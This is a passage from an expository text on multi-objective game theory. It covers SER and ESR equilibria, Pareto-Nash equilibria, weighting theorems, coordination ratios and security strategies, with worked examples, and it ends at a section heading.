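Nash proved that every finite game with single-number payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use lotteries. This guarantee also holds under ESR. Rădulescu and colleagues apply each player's utility function to every cell of the payoff table, which produces an ordinary game that they call the *trade-off game*. Its equilibria are the ESR equilibria of the original game.

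A game may have no equilibrium under SER. Rădulescu and colleagues prove this with a three-action game, and the two-action version below works the same way. Each cell shows the payoff vector that both players receive.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| **Right** | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

The row player likes imbalance and has the utility function $x^2+y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two scores. The column player likes balance and has the utility function $xy$. If they play Left with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the average payoff vector is

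$$\big(2(a+b),\ 4-2(a+b)\big).$$

The column player's best possible average is (2, 2), which it can always reach by setting $b=1-a$. Any equilibrium must therefore have $b=1-a$, and the row player's utility is then 8. But always playing Left would give the row player $8+8b^2$, and always playing Right would give it $8+8(1-b)^2$. At least one of these is greater than 8, so the row player can gain by changing strategy.

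In an ordinary game, if two actions are equally good responses, any lottery over them is equally good too, and Nash's proof relies on this. But here, when the column player tosses a fair coin, Left and Right are each worth 10 to the row player, while an even lottery over them is worth only 8. As $b$ rises past one half, the row player's best response jumps from always Right to always Left, skipping the even lottery that an equilibrium would need. Under ESR the same game does have an equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins.

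### When SER equilibria are guaranteed

Röpke and colleagues proved that an SER equilibrium exists if every player's utility function is continuous and *quasiconcave*. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two payoff vectors is never worth less than the worse of the two:

$$f\big(\lambda \mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}\big) \ge \min\{f(\mathbf{x}), f(\mathbf{y})\} \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

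With the other players' strategies fixed, mixing two of a player's strategies mixes their average payoff vectors in the same proportions. So if two strategies are best responses, any mixture of them is too. This rules out jumps like the row player's, and a standard theorem about games with infinitely many actions then guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

Röpke and colleagues interpret the condition as a preference for average returns across the objectives over an extreme return on one. Max-min satisfies it, and so does the product rule if no payoff falls below the fallback, so players who want balance in either of these senses avoid the problem. The theorem does not cover the threshold rule, because that rule's utility drops suddenly when safety falls below the minimum.

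Röpke and colleagues show that no similar guarantee holds when every player prefers extremes. They give both players the utility function $x^2+y^2$, which is strictly convex, so a lottery over actions with different average payoff vectors is always worse than the best of those actions. In their two-action game, a player's two actions never have the same average vector, so neither player would use a lottery. No pair of single actions is stable either, so the game has no equilibrium.

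### Different equilibria under the two criteria

Even when equilibria exist under both criteria, they need not be the same. Röpke and colleagues show this with a game in which both players receive the payoff vector in the cell and have the same utility function:

$$f(x,y)=0.1x+\max\{0,x\}\cdot\max\{0,y\}.$$

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **B** | (0, 1) | (−10, 0) |

Under ESR, the utilities are 0.1 if both play A, 0 if only one does, and −1 if both play B. A is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play A.

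Under SER, a player whose opponent always plays A can do better by mixing. Playing A with probability $x$ gives an average payoff of $(x, 1-x)$ and a utility of $1.1x-x^2$, which reaches its maximum of 0.3025 at $x=0.55$. The opponent's best response is to keep playing A, because playing B would risk the payoff of −10. Either player can be the one who mixes, so the game has at least two SER equilibria, and the single ESR equilibrium is not among them.

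Röpke and colleagues prove that any equilibrium under SER in which every player uses a single action is also an equilibrium under ESR. With no chance involved, both criteria give the same utility, so a player who cannot gain by switching to another single action under SER cannot gain by doing so under ESR. Switching to a lottery over actions cannot help either, because its value under ESR is an average of the values of single actions.

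The reverse can fail, as the last game shows, because under SER a lottery may be worth more than every action in it. The reverse holds if all the utility functions are *quasiconvex*, meaning that a mixture of two vectors is never worth more than the better of the two. Then no lottery can beat the best single action under either criterion, so both criteria give the same pure equilibria.

In that case, one can find all the pure equilibria by computing the utilities in each cell and checking whether anyone would switch. Extra objectives add work only when computing the utilities. The method also works when some players use SER and others ESR. However, a game may have no pure equilibrium, and each cell must contain a fixed payoff vector, not a random one. More importantly, max-min and the product rule, which suit players who want balance, are not quasiconvex, so the search can report pairs of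 actions that are not SER equilibria. This can't happen with weighted sums, which are quasiconvex. With any utility functions, the search misses equilibria that need lotteries.

### Two people sharing a gym

Röpke and colleagues also describe a game in which the players use different criteria. An occasional gym-goer and an athlete share a small gym with a treadmill and some weights. Each workout is scored on cardiovascular health and strength, in that order, and is less effective if both want the same equipment. The occasional gym-goer, whose payoffs come first, chooses the row.

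| | Cardio | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| **Cardio** | (4, 1); (4, 1) | (5, 1); (1, 4) |
| **Lifting** | (1, 4); (5, 1) | (1, 3); (1, 3) |

The occasional gym-goer uses ESR because each visit matters separately, and the utility function $x^2+y$ reflects a strong preference for running. The athlete uses SER because the average over a long training schedule matters, and the utility function $xy$ reflects a preference for balance. Applying these functions to each cell gives the trade-off game.

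| | Cardio | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| **Cardio** | 17; 4 | 26; 4 |
| **Lifting** | 5; 5 | 4; 3 |

The occasional gym-goer always runs, because 17 is more than 5 and 26 is more than 4. If the athlete then runs with probability $x$, the athlete's average payoff vector is $(1+3x,\ 4-3x)$, and its utility is

$$(1+3x)(4-3x)=4+9x-9x^2.$$

This is highest at $x=1/2$. The athlete divides sessions evenly between running and lifting, averages (2.5, 2.5) and gets a utility of 6.25. The occasional gym-goer finds the treadmill busy half the time and gets an expected utility of (17 + 26)/2 = 21.5. Neither gains by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one.

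Under ESR, running and lifting would each be worth 4 to the athlete, and so would every lottery over them. The even split would still be an equilibrium, but the athlete would have no reason to prefer it to lifting every day. Röpke and colleagues point out that 6.25 also exceeds 5, the athlete's highest utility anywhere in the trade-off game. Comparing 6.25 with 4 is more informative, because the athlete would get 4 under SER by doing the same exercise every time while the other player runs.

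### Turning an SER game into a single-objective game

If the utility functions are known, an SER game can still be rewritten as a single-objective game, but the new game has infinitely many actions. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) treats each mixed strategy as one action. In the gym example, the athlete's actions become the numbers from 0 to 1. When the other player always runs, action $x$ has the payoff $4+9x-9x^2$. Such games, with continuous payoffs, are called *continuous games*. Economists use them for problems such as firms choosing prices.

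A continuous game may have no equilibrium in single actions. Each action in the continuous game stands for a mixed strategy in the original game, so an SER game may have no equilibrium in mixed strategies.

The conversion also works in the other direction if each player's set of actions is convex. Röpke, Groenland and colleagues use an "identity game", in which the payoff vector has one entry for each action of each player, equal to 1 if the player took that action and 0 otherwise. Averaging these vectors gives the probability of each action. A utility function can then assign any payoff to any combination of probabilities. For example, a player who picks a number between −1 and 1 becomes a player with two actions, and the probability of one action encodes the number.

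Continuous games always have an equilibrium if players may choose their actions by lottery. In the multi-objective game, this means a lottery over mixed strategies, which the 2023 paper calls a *hierarchical strategy*. Every multi-objective game with continuous utility functions therefore has an equilibrium in hierarchical strategies. A player using such a strategy draws a mixed strategy once and keeps it for the whole run. For example, a bidder might have to give an automated auctioneer a single mixed strategy before a series of auctions.

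In the Left and Right game, for example, the row player tosses a coin once and then plays either Left or Right for the whole run, while the column player tosses a fresh coin every round. The average is (3, 1) or (1, 3), depending on the row player's toss, and either way the row player's utility is 10 and the column player's is 3. Mixing Left and Right within the run would lower the row player's utility. The column player can't gain by favouring one side, because it doesn't know how the row player's toss landed.

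This solution restores equilibrium by having each player apply SER within a run and average the resulting utilities across possible runs, as in ESR. That makes sense for the bidder, who commits to a strategy in advance, but less sense for a player who can change strategy at any time.

### Whether several objectives amount to one complicated objective

Röpke's dissertation notes that one might expect a multi-objective game to reduce to a single-objective one when the utility functions are known. This suggests a more general objection to the subject, that an agent with several objectives is just an agent with one complicated objective.

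The objection is correct for ESR with a known utility function, because replacing each payoff vector with its utility does not change any choice. The same is true of SER if the utility function is a weighted sum.

Under SER with a nonlinear utility function, it may be impossible to assign each outcome a single score so that the agent's choices maximise the average score. For example, under the product rule, the robot strictly prefers an even lottery between Fast and Careful to either action, a preference that violates the independence axiom. No scores for Fast and Careful can reproduce this preference, because the lottery's average score is halfway between them and so cannot be higher than both.

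Someone who holds the objection can correctly reply that the robot still maximises a single number, the utility of its average payoffs. The reduction to a continuous game makes this precise. However, this number applies to a whole lottery, so the claim is much weaker than it first appeared. Maximising it no longer guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and it doesn't provide a separate reward for each trip.

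A stronger reply is to redefine an outcome as a long run of trips and score the run by the product of its average speed and average safety. The robot can then maximise an expected score that is close to its SER utility. But the value of the next trip now depends on the earlier ones, since another fast trip helps less when the robot has already made many. A learning algorithm would therefore have to track the totals for speed and safety separately, even if its reward is a single number.

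The objection is also weaker when the utility function is unknown during training. For instance, the traffic controllers that Lin and colleagues describe must balance their objectives differently at peak and off-peak times. A strategy computed for one utility function may not be an equilibrium under another. But the payoff vectors and the way the traffic moves stay the same, so the controllers can learn these first and compute a strategy once the preferences are known.

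Combining the values into a single score can lose information the robot needs later. With equal weights in light traffic, Fast and Careful both score 2. A robot that recorded only these totals could not tell which mode to use if its owner later asked for more safety. Once the owner has settled on a utility function, the robot may well be maximising one objective, but it needed the separate scores to reach that point. If the owner will never reveal anything more about their preferences, the robot could maximise an average over the utility functions the owner might have, and the case for keeping the scores separate would be weaker.

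A related dispute concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They quote Silver and colleagues' claim that a single-number reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues acknowledge multi-objective methods but regard them as solutions to special cases. They prefer maximising one cumulative reward, which they consider more general.

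A single reward can represent a weighted sum. Under ESR, it can also represent an attitude to risk when the agent applies a known utility function to each outcome. It can't represent a nonlinear function of average payoffs, which SER allows, so Vamplew and colleagues are right that a single reward per outcome has limits. But this doesn't refute the broader claim that a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence, since an agent trained on one reward might still learn to keep track of several things that affect that reward. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that even if a single reward is enough, relying on one makes harmful results more likely. The equilibrium theorems don't bear on this safety argument, which depends on how trained agents behave.

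In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) later proposed one framework, based on utility functions, for both single-objective and multi-objective learning. They argued that learning several strategies at once could also help with problems usually treated as single-objective, including those where the objective is uncertain or the agent has to account for risk.

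## Equilibria when the weights are left open

To find an equilibrium under SER or ESR, one needs each player's utility function. If the players have not settled on one, or an analyst does not know it, one can still require that no player passes up a free improvement. A *Pareto-Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player, by changing only their own, can improve one objective without worsening another. In symbols, let $\mathbf{u}_i(s)$ be player $i$'s average payoff vector under the strategies $s$, and let $s_{-i}$ be the strategies of everyone else. Then $s$ is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

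$$\text{no } s_i' \text{ exists such that } \mathbf{u}_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \text{ Pareto-dominates } \mathbf{u}_i(s).$$

The comparison covers one player's objectives while the other players' strategies stay fixed. The definition reduces to Nash equilibrium when each player has a single objective, and to Pareto efficiency when there is only one player.

### A contribution game

Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to contribute to a shared garden or keep their money. Each scores the result on their own money and on the number of contributors, in that order.

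| | Contribute | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | (3, 2); (3, 2) | (0, 1); (5, 1) |
| **Keep** | (5, 1); (0, 1) | (1, 0); (1, 0) |

A neighbour who contributes loses 1 if the other keeps and 2 if the other contributes, so the average loss is $1+q$ if the other contributes with probability $q$. Contributing also raises the number of contributors by one. Neither neighbour can gain on one objective without losing on the other, so every pair of strategies, including lotteries, is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

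In one of these equilibria, both neighbours keep their money and each gets (1, 0). If both contributed, each would get (3, 2), which is better on both objectives. If both contribute with the same probability $p$, each averages $(1+3p-p^2,\ 2p)$. The pair is in equilibrium at every $p$, even though both scores rise for each neighbour as $p$ goes from 0 to 1.

### The weighting theorem

Shapley's 1959 paper connected these equilibria to ordinary ones. In a game played once, a set of mixed strategies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player maximises a weighted sum of their objectives, for some choice of strictly positive weights. The weights may differ from player to player. Lin and colleagues proved the same result for Markov games with finitely many states, actions and steps. If $G$ is the game and $G_\Lambda$ is the single-objective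 game produced by a list $\Lambda$ of weights for every player, then

$$\text{PNE}(G) = \bigcup_{\Lambda > 0} \text{NE}(G_\Lambda).$$

In the contribution game, let $w$ be the weight on money and $1-w$ the weight on the number of contributors. Contributing raises a neighbour's weighted score by $(1-w) - w(1+q)$, which is positive when

$$w < \frac{1}{2+q}.$$

The threshold is 1/3 if the other neighbour is sure to contribute and 1/2 if the other is sure to keep. The table gives the weighted scores for one weight in each range, assuming both neighbours use the same weight.

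| Weight on money | Both contribute | Lone contributor | Lone keeper | Both keep | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Both contribute |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | One contributes and the other keeps, or both toss a fair coin |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | Both keep |

When the weight on money is below 1/3, each neighbour contributes whatever the other does. Between 1/3 and 1/2, each wants to do the opposite of the other. Above 1/2, each keeps their money whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Any probabilities of contributing, $p$ for the first neighbour and $q$ for the second, also form an equilibrium if the first puts weight $1/(2+q)$ on money and the second puts $1/(2+p)$, because each is then indifferent between contributing and keeping.

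By the theorem, choosing any positive weights and solving the resulting game gives a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Since Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, a Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists. The equilibrium found depends heavily on the weights. In *Distribution-Valued Games*, Bürgin (2020) plotted 10,000 equilibria for each of several random games with two players and three actions per player. Every game had equilibria far apart from one another, though he had hoped they might cluster around a few points. He concluded that an algorithm should take the weights as input instead of choosing them itself.

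### Why suitable weights exist

To prove one direction, suppose the players are at a Nash equilibrium of a game with strictly positive weights. If a player could improve one objective without worsening any other, doing so would raise their weighted sum. This is impossible because each player is already playing a best response.

For the other direction, we start from a Pareto-Nash equilibrium and have to find the weights. If the other players' strategies are fixed in a game played once, the payoff vectors one player can attain are the weighted averages of finitely many vectors, one for each of that player's actions. They therefore form a *polytope*, a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. With two objectives, it is a polygon.

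As with the robot's lotteries, convexity ensures that every efficient point is optimal for some weights, but convexity alone does not stop one of these weights from being zero. Suppose the attainable set were a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The point (1, 0) is efficient, but for small $\theta$, a player there who gives up $\theta^2/2$ of the first objective gains about $\theta$ of the second. The rate of exchange improves without limit as the trade gets smaller. Some trade is therefore worth making however small the positive weight on the second objective, so (1, 0) is optimal only if that weight is zero. On a polygon, the rate of exchange at an efficient point has a limit, so a large enough finite weight on the first objective makes every such trade unattractive. The same holds for polytopes with more objectives.

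In a Markov game it is less obvious that the attainable vectors form a polytope. Suppose the delivery robot enters a motorway with probability $x$ and, once there, drives Fast with probability $y$. If it scores 4 on speed only when it does both, its average speed score is $4xy$. A robot that always does both averages 4, and one that never does either averages 0. If both probabilities are $1/2$, the average is 1 rather than the midpoint of 2, because the second choice matters only if the robot has entered the motorway.

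Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by describing a strategy through its *occupancy measure*, which lists the probability of the player being in each state and taking each action at each step. The probabilities cannot be negative, the player must be in the starting state at the first step, and the total probability of being in a state at each later step must equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. These are finitely many linear constraints, so the lists that satisfy them form a polytope. Each of these lists corresponds to a strategy, which can be recovered by dividing each entry by the total for its state at that step.

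The average payoff is a weighted sum of the entries, with the payoffs as weights, so the attainable payoff vectors also form a polytope. Averaging the robot's two lists gives a probability of one half for being on the motorway and driving Fast. The corresponding strategy is to enter half the time and then always drive Fast, which gives an average payoff of 2, as expected. Repeating the argument for each player gives all the weights the theorem requires.

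### The weak version and its gap

An algorithm rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so it helps to measure how far a set of strategies is from being one. In a single-objective game, the usual measure is the *Nash gap*, the most that any player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Lin and colleagues looked for a similar measure that does not fix the weights. For each possible change of strategy, their measure uses the weights that make the change least attractive. The result is simply the player's smallest gain on any objective:

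$$\text{gap}(s) = \max_i \max_{s_i'} \min_j \big[u_{i,j}(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_{i,j}(s)\big],$$

where $u_{i,j}$ is player $i$'s average score on objective $j$.

A strategy can have a gap of zero without being a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Suppose a single player chooses between two actions with payoffs (0, 0) and (1, 0). The first action is not efficient, because the second improves one objective without worsening the other. But switching from the first to the second with probability $p$ gains $(p, 0)$, whose smallest entry is 0, so the first action's gap is zero. If the first objective has weight $w$, the weighted gain is $wp$, which approaches zero as $w$ does but is positive whenever $w$ and $p$ are positive.

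A zero gap does establish a *weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can improve all of their objectives at once by changing only their own strategy. Lin and colleagues prove that these are exactly the Nash equilibria of the weighted games when some weights may be zero, provided each player has at least one positive weight. The proof needs only a convex attainable set, because zero weights no longer have to be ruled out. Bürgin allows zero weights in his statement of Shapley's theorem, so his version describes the weak equilibria. In the example with payoffs (0, 0) and (1, 0), putting all the weight on the second objective makes the two actions tie, so the inefficient one counts as a best response.

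For any choice of weights, the gap is no larger than the Nash gap of the weighted game, because the smallest number in a list never exceeds a weighted average of the list. An approximate Nash equilibrium of any weighted game is therefore an approximate weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium, with at most the same error. If the rules of the game are known, one can compute the gap exactly by solving one linear program per player. One can also use a related linear program to check whether a set of strategies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium in the full sense.

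However, the weak version can fail to rule out any pair of strategies. Suppose each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma also scores the outcome on tomorrow's weather. Neither prisoner can improve the weather, so neither can improve every objective by changing strategy, and every pair of strategies becomes a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium with a gap of zero. The only Pareto-Nash equilibrium is still for both to defect. A small gap is therefore informative only if each player can affect all of their objectives.

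### Too many equilibria, and some bad ones

The contribution game is an extreme case, but large numbers of Pareto-Nash equilibria are normal. Ismaili considers random games in which each of $n$ players has $\beta$ efficient actions against any combination of the others' actions. The expected number of Pareto-Nash equilibria in single actions is $\beta^n$. This number is 1 when each player has one best response, as is typical with a single objective. With five players and two efficient responses each, the expected number is 32, and the actual number lies between 16 and 48 with probability at least 7/8.

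Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Pareto-Nash equilibrium can be "ill-posed" as a goal for teams. In their example, two agents receive the same payoff vector, and each sets a dial between −1 and 1. Turning either dial up raises the team's average score on the first objective and lowers it on the second, so neither agent can improve both scores alone, and every pair of settings is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. But the first agent's dial has more effect on the first objective, and the second agent's on the second, so moving together from (0, 0) to (1/4, −1/4) raises the two scores by about 1.6% and 5.3%.

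This criticism combines two complaints. The first is that the players can end up somewhere that is worse for all of them. Nash equilibrium has the same defect even when the weights are known. If both neighbours put a weight of 0.6 on money, the only equilibrium is for both to keep, which gives each a weighted score of 0.6 when each could have 2.6. The second complaint, that the concept excludes too little, applies only when the weights are left open. If both neighbours put a weight of 0.2 on money, the only equilibrium is for both to contribute, but someone who doesn't know the weights cannot rule out anything.

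When all members of a team receive the same payoff vector, every joint strategy that is efficient for the team is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because if no joint change of strategy can improve one objective without worsening another, no individual change can either. Inefficient strategies can also be equilibria, so the problem is to find the efficient ones among them.

Wang and colleagues do this by choosing the agents' weights. In another of their examples, each of two agents picks the average of a random number. The team does best when these averages are 1 apart and add up to 0. Each agent also has two objectives that pull its number towards 1 and −1, and it maximises the team's score plus a weighted sum of these objectives. If both agents use the same weights, the best the team can get at equilibrium is −1.5625, with averages of 1/4 and −1/4. If one agent puts 3/4 of the weight on being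 near 1 and the other puts 3/4 on being near −1, the averages are 1/2 and −1/2, and the team gets −1.5, the highest possible score. Swapping the agents' weights makes both averages 0 and lowers the team's score to −1.75. Choosing weights this way can help, but it requires a single-number team score, which people with several values often don't have.

### Equilibria that are inefficient for the group

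In *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, Mannion and Rădulescu (2023) also asked whether efficient outcomes are stable, but for players with known utility functions. Both players receive the payoff vector in the cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **R** | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Mannion and Rădulescu tried a grid of strategies and weights, using SER. An outcome is efficient here if no joint strategy Pareto-dominates it. When both players used weighted sums, at least one Nash equilibrium was always efficient. This can be confirmed without a grid, because both playing L is an equilibrium whenever the column player's weight on the first objective is at least 1/3, and both playing R is one whenever that weight is at most 2/3. At least one of these conditions always holds, and both outcomes are efficient.

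When each player instead raised each score to the power of its weight and multiplied the results, some combinations of weights left only inefficient equilibria. For example, no equilibrium is efficient when the row player's weight on the first objective is 0.9 and the column player's is 0.42. In one equilibrium with these weights, the row player always plays L and the column player plays L 55% of the time, which gives average scores of (2.1, 1.45). If the row player played L 80% of the time and the column player played it 61.2% of the time, the averages would be about (2.102, 1.466), which is better on both objectives.

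Mannion and Rădulescu take their results as support for working with utility functions, since a search limited to efficient joint strategies may never find a stable one. This is a good objection to looking only at the group's Pareto front, but it doesn't apply to Pareto-Nash equilibrium, which compares only changes that one player can make alone. The inefficient equilibrium in the example is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. The loss is also small, about 1% on the second objective.

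### What leaving the weights open achieves

Lin and colleagues defend the concept because it does not require anyone to commit to a utility function in advance. Ismaili points out that if each player's utility always rises when one objective improves and none worsens, every equilibrium in single actions is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium among single actions, whatever the exact utility functions are. The same holds for lotteries under SER, but not under ESR, where a player may prefer an action whose average payoffs are dominated.

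This makes the set of Pareto-Nash equilibria useful for prediction, because an analyst who knows nothing about the players' priorities can still say that they will not settle outside it. The set is much less useful for recommending a strategy, because each equilibrium is stable for some weights, but not necessarily for the players' actual weights. If both neighbours keep their money, for example, the outcome is stable only if each puts a weight of at least 1/2 on money. The players may even have preferences for which nothing in the set is stable. In the Left and Right game, where one player likes balance and the other likes extremes, the two average scores always add up to 4, so every pair of strategies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, but none is an equilibrium under SER.

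People often know something about their priorities without knowing exact weights, and Ismaili suggests a way to use this. If the possible weights form a polytope, one can treat the weighted sum at each of its corners as a new objective and look for Pareto-Nash equilibria of the new game. Suppose we know only that each neighbour puts a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 on money. The new objectives are then the weighted scores at 0.1 and at 0.3. Contributing raises both scores whatever the other neighbour does, so the only Pareto-Nash equilibrium is for both to contribute, which is the best outcome for the pair. Without the limits on the weights, no outcome could be excluded.

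### Measuring the loss

In single-objective games, the standard measure of how much equilibrium behaviour can cost a group is the *price of anarchy*, or coordination ratio. It divides the players' total payoff in the worst equilibrium by the highest total they could achieve. With several objectives, the totals are vectors, and there may be several worst equilibria and several efficient totals. Ismaili (2015), in *Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, therefore defines a guarantee as a list of fractions $\rho$, one per objective. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of equilibrium totals and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of efficient totals. Then $\rho$ is a valid guarantee if

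$$\text{for every } y \in \mathcal{E} \text{ there is some } z \in \mathcal{F} \text{ with } y_k \ge \rho_k z_k \text{ for every objective } k.$$

The multi-objective coordination ratio is the set of valid guarantees that no other valid guarantee dominates. The analyst can compare different equilibria with different efficient totals, so does not have to decide which efficient total is best.

In the contribution game, both neighbours contributing gives totals of (6, 4), which no other outcome matches on either objective. The worst equilibrium gives (2, 0), so the ratio is (1/3, 0), and equilibrium guarantees a third of the money and none of the contributions. This is the worst case over all the weights the neighbours might put on the two objectives. If both neighbours are known to put a weight below 1/3 on money, equilibrium guarantees the full total on each objective.

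Ismaili also works through an invented example with five shops that each choose between two activities and score the results on revenue and sustainability. Of the 32 combinations of choices, 13 are Pareto-Nash equilibria. The guarantee for revenue is at most 65%, and as it rises from 50% to 65%, the guarantee for sustainability falls from 100% to 75%.

A third example models the tobacco industry and its potential customers. Customers care about money, addictive pleasure and life expectancy, while the industry cares only about money. Advertising always earns the industry more, so it advertises in every equilibrium. Both smoking and not smoking are efficient for a customer. If nobody smokes, the total per customer is \$48,000 and 75 years of life. If everyone smokes, it is \$36,000, all of it going to the industry, and 55 years. The ratio is 75% for money and 73% for life expectancy.

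These figures depend on which objectives are counted. Ismaili leaves addictive pleasure out of the totals because he regards addiction as irrational, although that pleasure still influences what customers choose. If the totals included the model's pleasure scores, every equilibrium would be efficient and the measured loss would be zero, because smokers would be trading money and years of life for pleasure. The coordination ratio avoids weighing the objectives against one another, but the analyst still has to decide which of them count towards the good of the group.

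## Guaranteeing acceptable results against an unpredictable opponent

An equilibrium strategy suits a player only while the other players keep to theirs. The delivery robot's owner may have no idea how traffic will behave, and may want a strategy that gives acceptable results whatever happens.

### The levels a strategy can assure

Suppose the robot drives Fast, Careful or Moderate with probabilities $f$, $c$ and $m$. Its average safety is $4c+1.5m$ in any traffic, and its average speed is $4f+1.5m$ in light traffic and $2f+1.5m$ in heavy traffic. The highest level $v$ that it can assure on both objectives is the solution of a linear program:

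$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } v \ \text{ subject to } \quad & 4f+1.5m \ge v, \quad 2f+1.5m \ge v, \quad 4c+1.5m \ge v,\\
& f+c+m=1, \quad f,c,m \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is to drive Moderate on every trip, which guarantees 1.5. If speed in heavy traffic has a weight of 2/3 and safety has a weight of 1/3, Fast and Careful each score 4/3 and Moderate scores 1.5, so no lottery can average more than 1.5 on both objectives. Without Moderate, the robot would do best to drive Fast two times in three and Careful otherwise, which guarantees only 4/3. Moderate is the best choice for an owner who cannot rule out heavy traffic, even though the even lottery dominates it in light traffic.

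One approach applies the max-min rule to worst-case averages, but someone who cares more about one objective may want to guarantee a high level on it and accept less on the other. A strategy's *security level* on an objective is its lowest average score there against anything the opponent might do. A strategy is a *Pareto-optimal security strategy* if no other strategy's security levels Pareto-dominate its own. Ghose and Prasad introduced the idea in *Solution concepts in two-person multicriteria games* (1989).

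Puerto and Perea (2014), in *On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games*, describe how to find all such strategies. Their method replaces $v$ in the linear program with a separate level for each objective and looks for the efficient combinations of levels. They also report Ghose's result that these strategies are exactly the ones that maximise a weighted sum of security levels for some positive weights. For the robot, heavy traffic is the worst case for speed and makes no difference to safety. The robot's Pareto-optimal security strategies are therefore those that are efficient in heavy traffic, namely the lotteries between Careful and Moderate and those between Moderate and Fast.

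Security levels are averages, and *Multicriteria goal games* (1998) objects that the result of a single play can be worse. The objection applies to the lottery that assures an average of 4/3, but not to Moderate, which scores the same on every trip.

### Worst cases that cannot happen together

Puerto and Perea give an example in which a player has only one action and loses a point on one objective or the other, depending on what the opponent does. The player's security levels are a loss of one point on each objective, although no single play can produce both losses.

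Hamel and Löhne (2017), in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, argue that security strategies are often too conservative for this reason. Suppose the robot can take a riverside route that scores (4, 1) or (1, 4), depending on other road users, or back streets that always score (1.1, 1.1). The security levels are (1, 1) for the riverside route and (1.1, 1.1) for the back streets, so only the back streets qualify as a security strategy. Yet the riverside route always scores 2.9 higher on one objective and only 0.1 lower on the other.

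Hamel and Löhne instead compare all the average payoff vectors each strategy might produce. One strategy replaces another only if each of its possible vectors is at least as good, on every objective, as some possible vector of the other. Neither route replaces the other under this test, so the owner still has to choose. Hamel and Löhne expect this, and propose computing a sample of the strategies that remain and showing the decision-maker the possible results of each.

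Counting the worst cases separately makes sense if the opponent can act on each objective separately. In another of Puerto and Perea's examples, a company competes with a rival on profit and public image. The rival chooses its advertising, which affects profits, and its factory's emissions, which affect the companies' images, so it can choose the worst case on both at once.

### The failure of the minimax theorem

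In a zero-sum game with single-number payoffs, a player who has to commit to a lottery before the opponent does loses nothing by it. This is von Neumann's *minimax theorem*. If $p(x,y)$ is the player's average payoff when the player uses lottery $x$ and the opponent uses lottery $y$, then

$$\max_x \min_y \, p(x,y) = \min_y \max_x \, p(x,y).$$

If the player can get at least $c$ whenever the opponent announces a lottery in advance, then the player has a single lottery that gets at least $c$ against all of the opponent's lotteries.

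With payoff vectors, the requirement "at least $c$" becomes a *target set* of payoff vectors that the player declares acceptable. The theorem then fails, because a player may have an acceptable response to every lottery the opponent announces but no single lottery that is acceptable against all of them. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple example in which two players each pick a number between 0 and 1, and the result is acceptable only if the numbers are equal. A player who knows the opponent's number can match it, but no single number matches every number the opponent could pick.

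The same failure occurs in a guessing game, and this case matters for learning. Each morning the robot guesses whether traffic will be light or heavy, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Its *regret* for a fixed guess is the score it would have had by making that guess every morning, minus the score it had. The two objectives are to minimize its regret for always guessing Light and its regret for always guessing Heavy.

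| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Guess Light** | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| **Guess Heavy** | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The target set contains the vectors in which neither regret is positive. If the robot guesses Light with probability $x$ and traffic is light with probability $y$, the average regrets are

$$\big((1-x)(2y-1),\ -x(2y-1)\big).$$

A robot could always meet the target by guessing the more likely traffic if it knew $y$, but it can't without knowing $y$. If traffic is certain to be light, the first regret is $1-x$, so meeting the target requires always guessing Light. If traffic is certain to be heavy, the second regret is $x$, so meeting the target requires always guessing Heavy. No single lottery does both, and the best one is a fair coin toss, which keeps each regret to at most 1/2.

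The minimax theorem still holds for any one weighting of the regrets. With weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second, the weighted regret is $(2y-1)(w-x)$. Setting $x=w$ makes this zero whatever the traffic does. The safe lottery therefore depends on the weighting, and no single lottery is safe for all weightings. The same failure complicates training language models on comparisons along several criteria, where it matters which side moves first, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back to Blackwell*.

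### Blackwell's approachability theorem

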